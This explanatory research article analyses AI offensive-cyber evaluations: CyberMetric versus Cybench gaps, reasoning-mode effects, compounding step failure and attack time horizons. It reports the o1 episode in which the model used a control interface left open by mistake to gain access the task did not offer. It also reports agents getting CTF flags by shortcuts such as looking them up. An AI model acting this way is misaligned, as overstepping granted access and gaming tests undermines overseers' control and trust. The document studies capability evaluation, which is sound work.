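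### Why the percentages cannot be subtracted

Qwen3-32B scored 88% on CyberMetric and 10% on Cybench, but this 78-point gap depends on how hard the testers made each benchmark.

CTFAgent's results show how much the gap between knowledge and practical scores depends on the choice of tasks. The agent solved 73% of the InterCode-CTF tasks, 9% of the harder NYU CTF set, and 19 of the 46 tasks (41%) in the picoCTF 2024 competition, which placed it in the top quarter of nearly 7,000 competitors. Compared with a knowledge score of 86%, the gap is 13 points on InterCode-CTF and 77 points on the NYU set.

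The information testers supply matters just as much. He and colleagues describe an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 publicly documented flaws. It succeeded with 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw, and with 7% without it.

So does the number of attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is

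1 − (1 − p)^10

A model with a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Meta counted the best of ten attempts, while Sanz-Gómez and colleagues counted only one, so Meta's 25% on Cybench is weaker than the second study's 28% by much more than three points.

A simple model of test scores makes the problem more precise. Suppose that a single ability θ determines how well an AI model does on both questions and tasks, and that each item has a difficulty b. In the Rasch model, which is common in educational testing, the chance of success is

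P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An AI model then scores 88% on items whose difficulty is 2.0 units below its ability, and 10% on items 2.2 units above it. Qwen3-32B's two scores could therefore come from a single ability, measured with easy questions and with hard tasks. The gap alone doesn't prove that answering knowledge questions and completing practical tasks require different abilities.

The models' rankings are more informative. If both tests measured a single ability, GPT-5's 28% on Cybench would put it about 1.25 units above Qwen3-32B in that ability. It should then have scored around 96% on CyberMetric, or slightly less because of errors in the answer key. It scored 87%, one point below Qwen3-32B. A shortfall that large on 4,500 questions is very unlikely to be due to chance, although Cybench has only 35 or so tasks, so chance may have exaggerated GPT-5's lead there and made the predicted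 score too high. The calculation is crude because items vary in difficulty, but it suggests that the two tests measured partly different abilities.

The knowledge scores in all these studies overstated what the models could do in practice for anyone who takes 88% to mean a competent hacker, at least with the tools and safeguards the models had at the time. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues went further and concluded that the gap revealed "a fundamental limitation in current AI architectures". Their data could not support that conclusion, and later evidence counts against it, since GPT-6 Astra was completing AISI's hardest test network about a year later.

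The practical scores are also imperfect measures of skill. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six leading models at 240 CTF tasks. It could confirm genuine exploitation from the agents' records for only 62 to 87% of the flags they recovered. Agents can also get flags through shortcuts, such as recalling a memorised solution or looking up the flag. If agents took similar shortcuts in the earlier studies, those models were even less capable in practice than their CTF scores suggest.

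### The missing correlation

Samples of four models are too small to settle whether knowledge scores predict practical ability, and there seems to be no published correlation between the two across many models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* comes closest. For it, the Shanghai AI Laboratory selected 18 models, four sets of security and IT questions (including CyberMetric and SecEval), and Cybench.

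The laboratory put these tests to a different use. It combined the question scores with general benchmarks into a single capability score for each model:

capability = 0.5 × (mean of general scores) + 0.5 × (mean of security scores)

The general half includes programming, mathematics and tasks for agents. If models with a high capability score also do well on Cybench, their programming skill may fully explain this, and the security questions may add nothing. The laboratory also rescaled every test so that the weakest model got 0 and the strongest got 1, which can make trivial differences look large. If CyberMetric scores ran from 80% to 90%, for example, a two-percentage-point lead would become a fifth of the scale.

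Correlating the raw question scores with Cybench scores would be more useful, but the result would be very uncertain even with 18 models. A correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.78, which ranges from almost no relation to a strong one.

The answer would also depend on the choice of models. The laboratory's sample ranges from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything. A high correlation across such a range would not help a developer much in comparing two leading models with similar knowledge scores, which is usually the comparison that matters. The CTFKnow results illustrate this, although both of its tests consist of questions rather than practical tasks. The correlation between multiple-choice and open-ended scores is 0.77 across all five models, but 0.12 among the three that scored above 85% on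 multiple choice.

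## Whether reasoning training raises attack performance more than knowledge scores

If knowledge questions and practical tasks measure partly different abilities, a change in training could improve one without changing the other. The Shanghai AI Laboratory thinks reasoning has this effect. In the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, it argued that as attacks become more complex and realistic, the bottleneck "shifts from raw knowledge to applied, instrumental reasoning", so standard benchmarks may underestimate a model's offensive potential.

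The claim is that reasoning training adds more to attack scores than to knowledge scores. A high attack score from a reasoning model isn't enough to support it, because reasoning models tend to be newer and may simply know more.

### Comparing two gains

Suppose that a model comes in two versions which differ only in whether they reason at length. Let K₀ and K₁ be the knowledge scores without and with reasoning, and A₀ and A₁ the scores on practical attack tasks. The claim is that the difference in gains is positive:

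D = (A₁ − A₀) − (K₁ − K₀) > 0

Percentage points are a poor unit for D because knowledge scores are often close to their ceiling. A model that goes from 88% to 94% has halved its errors but gained only six points. Log-odds avoid most of this problem. They are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the Rasch model described earlier, the log-odds of success equal θ − b, the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. If θ rises, the log-odds rise by the same amount on easy and hard items. So if reasoning only improved a single ability that both tests measure, D would be about zero in log-odds, but usually not in percentage points. The same increase in ability raises a score of 88% to 94%, 50% to 68%, and 10% to 19%, so the practical tasks would seem to benefit more even though reasoning had no extra effect on them.

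Log-odds are infinite for a score of 0 or 100%, so analysts usually add half a success and half a failure to each count. Errors in an answer key also lower the best knowledge scores, which can hide part of a gain.

### A worked example: alias0 and alias1

Two models in the results of Sanz-Gómez and colleagues seem to fit the claim well. From alias0 to its successor alias1, SecEval fell from 78% to 72% while Cybench rose from 14% to 31%. In percentage points, D is 17 − (−6) = 23. In log-odds:

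- Cybench: ln(0.31/0.69) − ln(0.14/0.86) = −0.800 + 1.815 = 1.015
- SecEval: ln(0.72/0.28) − ln(0.78/0.22) = 0.944 − 1.266 = −0.322
- D = 1.015 + 0.322 ≈ 1.34

The odds of solving a Cybench task nearly tripled, while the odds of answering a SecEval question correctly fell by about a quarter.

However, SecEval gives the largest D of the four knowledge tests. Scores on the other three hardly changed, and using the average of all four lowers D to about 1.1. The Cybench gain is only six tasks out of 35, so even with SecEval, the 95% confidence interval for D runs from about 0.1 to 2.5. On an easier set of CTFs, both models scored 67%.

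It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning, so the example only illustrates the calculation. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe alias1 as an "enhanced configuration with advanced reasoning capabilities" and credit those capabilities for the Cybench result. But a new version may also have a different base model or training data, and other scores suggest that more than reasoning changed. The SecEval score fell by six points, which is over four standard errors and so probably not chance. Precision at picking out personal data in text, a task that has little to do with hacking, rose from 0.36 to 0.52.

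The solving times are more suggestive. Both models solved 14 of the easier CTFs for which Sanz-Gómez and colleagues list times. Alias1 was slower on all eight that took alias0 less than two minutes and faster on all six that took alias0 longer, one of which it solved in under 4 minutes instead of 37. Some of this is regression to the mean, since any model would probably do better on a task where alias0 happened to get stuck. But the pattern is what one would expect if deliberation wastes time on easy tasks and saves it on hard ones, which would also fit the experience of XBOW's makers.

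### Pairs of models in the Shanghai results

The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* has better comparisons, because the laboratory tested three models with thinking mode off and on. It also tested two pairs of closely related models: DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which have the same number of parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5. All the models took the laboratory's four question sets and attempted the 40 tasks in Cybench.

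The table gives each pair's scores, first without reasoning and then with it. The last three columns are in log-odds, calculated from the laboratory's results. The knowledge gain is the average over the four question sets.

| | Mean knowledge score (%) | Cybench tasks solved | Knowledge gain | Cybench gain | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.9 → 78.3 | 0 → 2 | −0.07 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
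| Qwen3-32B | 83.4 → 84.1 | 2 → 7 | 0.08 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.3 → 86.6 | 8 → 9 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 83.4 → 86.7 | 4 → 10 | 0.34 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 82.3 → 81.1 | 1 → 4 | −0.09 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

The laboratory reports conflicting Cybench scores for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Its results table gives 10% for V3 and 25% for R1, but its conclusions give 25% for V3 and 7.5% for R1, which would mean that reasoning hurt performance. The table is almost certainly right, because its scores add up to the 90 solved tasks that the laboratory counts elsewhere, while using the figures from the conclusions would bring the total to 89.

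These results are the best evidence for the claim. D is positive for four of the five pairs, and reasoning raised the total number of solved tasks from 15 to 32 out of 200, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. Knowledge scores barely moved, and for two pairs they fell. The evidence is weaker for only the three models with a real switch. They went from 10 to 18 solved tasks out of 120, a difference of 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance.

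Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the three switchable models, gained just one task, possibly because a model can still reason with its thinking mode off. The laboratory's scaffold had every agent assess the situation in writing before each action, and a strong model may get much of the benefit that way. But the message limit favoured thinking. Each attempt ended after 30 messages, however long they were, so a model that thought at length before each message could do more computing.

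The laboratory's other test, PACEbench, is closer to a real attack. The 2025 version had 15 scenarios: nine with a single known flaw, three with several machines, one chained attack across two parts of a network, and two with a firewall in front of the target. Agents had up to five attempts at each. Reasoning probably helped less here than on Cybench, though it should have helped more if longer attacks depend more on reasoning. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0 to 10 out of 100, but Qwen3-8B stayed at 0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 41.7, the highest score of any model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 13.3 and V3 scored 6.7, while Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B both scored 0. PACEbench was too hard for most of the open models, so the zeros may hide some improvement.

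The laboratory wrote that reasoning models "consistently pose a higher risk" in automated attacks, but GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 16.7, higher than DeepSeek-R1. No model completed the chained attack, so the results can't show that reasoning enables a model to complete a long attack.

For the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory expanded PACEbench to 32 environments and tested ten newer models, now scored on a scale from 0 to 1. The four models in its "reasoning" category scored between 0.170 and 0.335, and the six in its "standard" category scored between 0.012 and 0.166. However, the standard category includes Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which are generally considered reasoning models. If they were moved, the two categories' scores would overlap, because Grok 4 had the lowest score of all, 0.012.

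The scores for attacks through a firewall are also uncertain. The laboratory writes that no model succeeded, but its table shows one success out of three for each of three models. Removing those points would leave the same four models in the lead. More fundamentally, the new attack results can't be used to calculate D because they include no on/off pairs and no knowledge scores. The laboratory repeated its claim about instrumental reasoning almost word for word, but the 2026 data add little support for it.

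### Security questions that require reasoning

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the kind of analysis that security staff do when they investigate an attack. The researchers, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, wrote 609 questions about logs of malicious software and 588 about threat reports. They found no "step-change" in performance from reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, though they had expected these models to do much better than the rest, as they do in programming and mathematics.

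This suggests that K₁ − K₀ is small, which is consistent with the claim. But D also depends on the practical gain, which CyberSOCEval doesn't measure, and D would be zero if reasoning added nothing to either kind of task. The comparison also uses different models at their default settings, so differences in size and training could hide a benefit from reasoning.

The result also poses a problem for the claim because CyberSOCEval's questions require more than recall. The model receives the log or report, often has to combine several parts of it, and must select every correct option. Scores ranged from 23 to 34% on the logs and from 43 to 53% on the reports, so a ceiling effect can't explain the missing gain. If deliberation made models better at security reasoning in general, it should have raised scores on these questions.

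Deason and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained these models to reason about security. If so, the Cybench gains may instead have come from better programming and mathematics, the fields in which reasoning models improved most, since many CTFs are programming or cryptography puzzles. Reasoning training could then raise CTF scores but help much less with an intrusion, where the hard part is often making sense of an unfamiliar network.

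*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) provides a direct comparison on simulated networks. The agent saw a text description of the machines it had found and chose from three types of action, such as logging in to a machine with a leaked password. It had up to 100 steps to take over the whole network. An advantage of this highly simplified simulation is that the agent doesn't have to install software or debug commands, so its score depends mostly on planning.

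With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on 500 knowledge questions rose from 74.2 to 78.2, but the share of machines it took over on the harder of the two networks fell from 100% to 77%. The drop is surprising because reasoning should help with planning. Both versions took over the easier network completely. D is therefore negative, although neither change is well established. The knowledge gain is about 1.5 standard errors, and the 77% is an average of five runs, so one or two stuck runs would explain the drop. The version without thinking also had little margin, since it needed 75 steps on average to finish the harder network.

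OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. The reasoning model o3 beat GPT-4o on the questions, 76.4 to 72.0, but gained control of only 20% of the harder network, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. On the easier network, o3 led 83% to 63%. Another reasoning model, o1-preview, did worse on both networks than a program that chose actions at random. It scored 77 on the questions, so it can presumably plan better than that program, and it may have refused the task or had trouble with the required format.

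Zhang and colleagues concluded that reasoning models did not outperform their counterparts on security tasks, but some of the overall scores behind this conclusion are unreliable. For example, they report 50.8 for o4-mini, but its eight task scores average 59.4. The overall scores for the two versions of Claude do match the averages of their task scores.

The same study also contains some evidence for the claim. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked nine models without a thinking mode to think step by step before each action. On the simulated networks, seven improved, one stayed the same, and the average gain was 2.3 points. On the other tasks, which include the knowledge questions, the average change was −0.1. The average for the networks combines large changes in both directions. GPT-4o gained 17 points on the networks and lost two on the other tasks, while Llama 3.1 70B lost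 17 points on the networks. The experiment also tested a prompt, and reasoning training may have a different effect.

### Tests from 2026 that switch reasoning on and off

Several studies from 2026 varied only the amount of reasoning in a single model. The effect on practical tasks ranged from none to a gain of more than ten points.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports the most consistent gain, with thinking mode adding 6 to 10 points for every agent system and configuration. Agent design mattered more. With GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, the best system scored 85% and a competing one 61%.

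By contrast, *CT0* (2026) found that turning thinking on had almost no effect on 171 subtasks from 40 security challenges. Alias3-max solved 97 subtasks with thinking and 96 without, and Mistral Large 4 solved 93 either way. The number of challenges fully completed rose from 13 to 17 for alias3-max and stayed at 14 for Mistral Large 4. Completing a challenge is closer to completing an attack than solving a subtask is, but the gain of four challenges is less than one standard error and may be due to chance. The agents also had only five rounds for each subtask, which left little room for a long plan to help.

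*SWE-Test* (2026) examines one early part of an attack, finding a weakness in software. GLM-5.1 worked at three levels of reasoning effort. At each level it made 60 attempts with feedback from the program and another 60 without:

| Reasoning effort | With feedback (%) | Without feedback (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 3.3 |
| High | 38.3 | 18.3 |

High effort helped in both conditions, by 13 and 12 points over low effort. Each gain is between 1.6 and 2 standard errors, so both are probably real, but they may be much smaller or larger than measured. If reasoning mainly helped models interpret results and recover from mistakes, the gain should have been larger with feedback than without it. It was about the same in points and smaller in log-odds (0.6 with feedback, 1.1 without), although the samples are too small to conclude much from that difference.

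The results may be mixed because an agent can sometimes replace thinking with action. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which covers ordinary software tasks rather than hacking, switching off thinking lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in one scaffold and made little difference in two others. In those two, the model took more steps with thinking off, with the median rising from 104 to 126 in one and from 56 to 79 in the other. Trying things and reading the results may have partly made up for the lost thinking. If so, the benefit of reasoning in a security test depends on how freely the agent can experiment. It can often do so in a simulated network with no defenders, but in a real network each failed attempt may alert someone.

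None of these studies reports knowledge scores for the same switch, so D is unknown for current models. If reasoning still adds as little to knowledge scores as it did in the Shanghai results, D is positive wherever there is a practical gain. That would support a modest version of the claim, in which knowledge scores don't reflect a real but variable benefit, often around ten points.

CTFs are becoming less useful for measuring this benefit because the leading models now fail few of the tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the harder version of Cybench, which gives the agent less guidance.

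### Instrumental reasoning

The laboratory's claim is specifically about instrumental reasoning, which means taking a step for the sake of a later one. A model can get better at CTFs without improving at instrumental reasoning, for example by making fewer programming mistakes.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, came closest to measuring it. They built 12 vulnerable web systems and divided an attack on each into stages. In the decision-making stage, the model receives a list of weaknesses and the result of its last action, then rates each weakness from 0 to 4 according to how useful it would be to exploit next. Security experts rated the same lists. The score compares the two sets of ratings:

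P = ρ × J

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's ranking and the experts' ranking. J is the number of weaknesses that both put at the top divided by the number that either did, so it ranges from 0 when their top choices are all different to 1 when they are all the same.

The models averaged 0.25, while ranking weaknesses by their standard severity ratings, without any AI, scored 0.245. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.32, compared with 0.28 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.34 for Qwen-Max, the highest score. So reasoning training seems to have added little at the stage where it should matter most.

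The models' explanations suggest that this happened because they judged each weakness separately by the damage it could do and ignored which step had to come first. In one system, the attacker had to log in before reaching a more serious flaw. The experts put the login first, but GPT-4o overlooked the dependency. The model could describe both weaknesses, so more knowledge would not have fixed the mistake.

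In one further experiment, the researchers told the models to follow an explicit series of steps. DeepSeek-R1 rose to 0.55 and DeepSeek-V3 to 0.48, but four of the nine models got worse. R1 already reasons before it answers, so the instructions probably helped it by directing its attention rather than by making it think more. In another, the researchers instead supplied the correct goal for each step, which doubled the average score to 0.50 and raised R1's to 0.66. This gain is a rough measure of the planning that the models could not do themselves.

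It is less clear that such planning is the main bottleneck in a whole attack. Yang, Cheng and colleagues ran complete attacks with GPT-4o and replaced its work with experts' answers, one stage at a time. Supplying the right list of weaknesses raised the success rate by 19 points, from 31% to 50%. Filtering the list added three points, and supplying the right decisions added another 14. Finding weaknesses mattered at least as much as deciding how to act on them. With 36 attacks per condition, the difference between 19 and 14 points means little, but the results don't support the idea that reasoning has replaced information as the limiting factor.

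Agreement with experts is also an indirect measure, since a model might find a good route that they would not have chosen. A more direct test would change the later value of an action and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. For example, testers could let an agent spend some effort recovering a password. In half of the runs, the agent would already know that a machine further on requires that password, and in the other half it would know that the machine is open to everyone. The measure would be

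I = P(recovers the password | needed later) − P(recovers the password | not needed)

An agent that collects every password out of habit would score 0, even if this helped it in attacks. Running the test with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning training improves this ability.

The best-known example so far of instrumental reasoning in a hacking test arose by accident. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, which reports on the model's safety tests, describes a CTF task in which the target machine had failed to start. The model looked for the cause and found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the flag. To reach its goal, the model had obtained access that the task did not offer. OpenAI noted that this resembled a long-standing concern that capable AI systems will acquire resources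 as a means to almost any goal.

The episode shows that a reasoning model could do this in 2024, but not how often. Without a matching run with reasoning off, it also can't show that reasoning training was responsible. The open interface made the detour unusually easy. Still, no one had written a question about it, and a fixed set of questions can't include a solution that its writers didn't foresee. There have since been more elaborate examples in AISI's Zero Energy range, where models ran experiments and built their own tools to get further.

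## How success on single steps adds up to success in a whole attack

A model that handles most steps of an attack well may still almost never complete one, because its chances of failing accumulate. The simplest way to calculate this assumes that an attack has n steps, that the model must complete all of them, and that it succeeds at each with the same probability p, whatever happened before. It then completes the first two steps with probability p × p, and all n with probability

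P = p^n

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a given level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table applies both formulas, using 32 steps because AISI's simulated corporate network has that many:

| Success per step | Success over 32 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
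| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 69 steps |

A model that gets 90% of steps right would nearly always fail at an attack with many steps. When accuracy is already high, a small gain lets the model complete much longer attacks. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the length of attack that it can complete half the time. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when the length of task a model can complete is growing quickly.

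Knowledge benchmarks are poorly suited to showing such gains. About 2 to 3% of CyberMetric's questions are faulty, which is more than the difference between 98% and 99%. Answering a question is also different from completing a step in an attack, so a knowledge score can't simply be used as p.

### What a retry is worth

Now suppose that the model can try each step twice, and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. With p = 0.90, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, so its success rate per step becomes

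1 − (1 − 0.90)² = 0.99

Retrying failed steps raises the chance of completing all 32 steps from 3% to 72%, although the model knows no more than before. It repeats only about three steps on average. Restarting the whole attack helps far less. Two complete attempts without retries would give a 7% chance that at least one succeeds, and it would take 37 to reach 72%.

Whether recovery matters more than knowledge depends on why the steps fail. Let k be the probability that the model knows what a step requires, and e the probability that it carries the step out correctly if it knows. Then p = k × e. A retry gives the model another chance to carry out the step but does not supply missing knowledge, so it raises the success rate per step to k × (1 − (1 − e)²). The table shows the chance of completing 32 steps for two models that both start with a p of about 0.90:

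| | No change | Perfect knowledge | One retry per step | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 0.95, e = 0.95 | 4% | 19% | 18% | 92% |
| k = 0.99, e = 0.91 | 4% | 5% | 56% | 77% |

For the model in the top row, missing knowledge and poor execution cause about the same number of failures, so perfect knowledge and a retry help about equally. For the other model, poor execution causes nine in ten failures, so perfect knowledge would hardly help. A knowledge benchmark measures something close to k, but it doesn't measure e or the ability to recover, so it can't distinguish a model that would complete 4% of attacks from one that would complete 56%.

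### Where the simple model breaks down

A retry helps only if the model notices that the step failed. If it notices half of its failures, the success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.945 rather than 0.99, and the chance of completing the attack is 16% instead of 72%. Some failures in an intrusion are easy to miss. For example, a search that overlooks a machine can return a normal-looking list of the others.

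After noticing an error, an agent must still find its cause and correct it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, describes a study that divided self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Models that detected more errors did not reliably correct more of them. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help, while the strongest of the three models corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model started with 94% of its answers right, against 66% for GPT-3.5, so its few errors were probably harder to fix. After correction, it would still have about 95% of its answers right, against about 75% for GPT-3.5. An agent in a network also gets error messages, which should make detection easier than it was in that study.

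Steps also differ in difficulty, which an average doesn't show. If 31 steps always succeed and one succeeds 36% of the time, the average is 98%, but the model completes only 36% of attacks, not the 52% expected if every step succeeded 98% of the time (0.98^32). One retry per step would raise the 52% to 99%, but the 36% to only 59%. The steps in AISI's 32-step range are similarly uneven. The best run in its early 2026 study completed 22 steps, but these represented only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole range.

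A failure can also make later failures more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without deliberation, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

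The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. More errors in the history led to more errors later, even in larger models, but models that think before answering were largely unaffected. When models had to carry out many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, whereas its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. This is strong evidence that reasoning can greatly increase the number of steps a model can carry out when knowledge is held constant, although adding numbers is much simpler than attacking a network.

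A step may be harder in a longer task, even if the model has made no earlier errors. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths, one with twice as many steps, and compared their accuracy on the steps both versions shared. In all four experiments, the longer version lowered accuracy on those steps. Longer lists of input seem to have caused much of the drop. If hacking works the same way, a success rate measured in short exercises will be too high to use as p in a long attack.

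An attack on a real network can be more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, because the network may offer several routes to the same goal. A second route past an obstacle works like a retry, and may work better, because whatever blocked the first route may not block the second. In the Zero Energy range, for instance, AISI had not planted a route, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra found their own.

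### How long a task models can complete

Counting steps is awkward because two testers may divide the same attack differently. The research non-profit METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR fitted a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts success half the time.

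Ord proposed a simple explanation of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, or "half-life". This is p^n with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR found it to be four to six times shorter. Success therefore falls faster on short tasks, and more slowly on long ones, than a constant failure rate predicts.

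Ord later concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao shows that this doesn't follow from the curves, because the combined curve would have the same shape if each task had a constant failure rate and some tasks were harder for the model than others. Repeated runs suggest that these differences in difficulty are large. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, about 60% would be expected to. A model that fails a task is therefore likely to fail it again, and the retry formula is too optimistic for whole tasks.

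Time horizons in offensive security have grown quickly. *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) cites a June 2025 estimate of six minutes at 50% success, based on five benchmarks and a single attempt at each task. In spring 2026, the safety research firm Lyptus Research estimated a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

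The three-hour horizon applies to a budget of two million tokens. With a larger budget, the estimate rose to 10.5 hours. Under Ord's formula, that increase raises the chance of completing a 14-hour attack from 4% to 40%. AISI also found that small token budgets make horizons look too short.

The latest measurement, from May 2026, had no tasks long enough to show where success would begin to fall for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the stricter 80% horizon and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon by this measure was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt.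 GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. Without the token limit, AISI could not calculate a horizon at all.

The estimates for long tasks are uncertain for other reasons too. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on them. It also relied on experts' time estimates for most of the shorter tasks. All the tasks are self-contained, so a model that completes a 12-hour task might not be able to find its way through a network for 12 hours.

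### AgentCyberRange

AgentCyberRange (Liu et al., June 2026) tests how much it helps an agent to be given knowledge it would otherwise have to find. Its post-exploitation part consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Of these, 43 lie on the intended attack paths and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services, so an agent can waste most of its effort on machines that don't advance the attack. Some networks also have antivirus software, traps for intruders or a simulated defender who reacts to suspicious activity.

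The agent starts with the address of an entry point and has to take over as many machines as it can within 500 steps and two hours. It proves it controls a machine by leaving a file there for the testing software to find. Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, each with three attempts per network at three levels of help. At the lowest level, the agent received only the entry point. The middle level added a map of the network, and the highest also included specific weaknesses and hints such as the location of leaked passwords.

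The table gives the average percentage of target machines that each system took over:

| | Entry point only | With network map | With map, weaknesses and hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
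| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

Even with the weaknesses and hints, GPT-5.5 took over fewer than half of the machines. The map alone made almost no difference. All the extra information together raised its score by 15 points, about a fifth of the gap between its unaided score and 100%. The size of this gain is uncertain because the percentages seem to be based on only 41 machines, so 15 points is about six machines per attempt. But all six systems did better with full help than without it, so the gain is probably real.

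These hints went beyond what a knowledge benchmark tests, because a model might know everything about a type of weakness without knowing that a particular machine has it. If an agent has both kinds of information and still fails, better general knowledge alone seems unlikely to help. The agent might lack the skill to carry out the attack, but the limits on steps and time may also have stopped some attempts early. Refusals complicate the results for Claude Opus 4.7, since Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which it declined to continue.

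The score counts machines, so 31.7% does not mean that GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of attacks. Suppose that every network were a single chain of five machines and that the agent took over each with probability p once it had reached it. The average share of machines taken over would be

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

A share of 31.7% then corresponds to p = 0.64 and an 11% chance of taking over the whole chain. The 46.3% share with hints corresponds to p = 0.75 and a 24% chance. In this simplified case, a fairly modest gain per machine more than doubles the chance of a complete attack. The real networks differed widely, and the best agents took over almost all of some but could not get past the entry point in others.

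Repeated attempts also helped less than they would have if every machine were equally difficult and every attempt independent. Under those conditions, an agent that succeeds 31.7% of the time would succeed at least once in three attempts on more than 68% of the machines. GPT-5.5 did so on 43.9%. With full hints, the expected figure was 85%, but the actual figure was 68.3%. Some machines were evidently much harder for GPT-5.5 than others, as in METR's data.

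But a second attempt sometimes succeeded because the agent tried a different approach. On one machine, GPT-5.5 failed in one run with a standard attack toolkit and succeeded in another by writing its own exploit. Its best attacks were already long. In one network it took over a machine, found a password there that let it take over a second, and used the second to reach a third part of the network. It did not finish the attack because it did not obtain the password for the last system.

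In the failures Liu and colleagues examined, agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness and did not search systematically after a break-in. In one case, the agents took over an internal wiki but did not search it for the passwords that would have opened the next system. An agent designed for penetration testing failed on the same cases. These failures resemble those in PentestEval, where models judged each weakness separately and overlooked which step had to come first.

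### Models that name the flaw and still fail

Transcripts can show more directly whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge. Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, presented an analysis of transcripts in *Watching Agents Work* at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in 2026. Koyalwar told a range of general-purpose models to attack 54 vulnerable websites without source code or hints, then read the transcripts of the failed attempts.

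Of 54 failures, 46 came after the model had attacked the right flaw. Only one was clearly a failure to find the flaw. One model named the flaw and the technique three times over 40 turns but did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because of one wrongly formatted character. A third read the correct machine name in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one.

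This is close to the case above in which execution causes nine in ten failures. In the study by Ji and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo had not identified the right weakness in 52 of its 61 failures. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that when newer models fail, it is less often because they didn't recognise the weakness and more often because they couldn't finish exploiting it.

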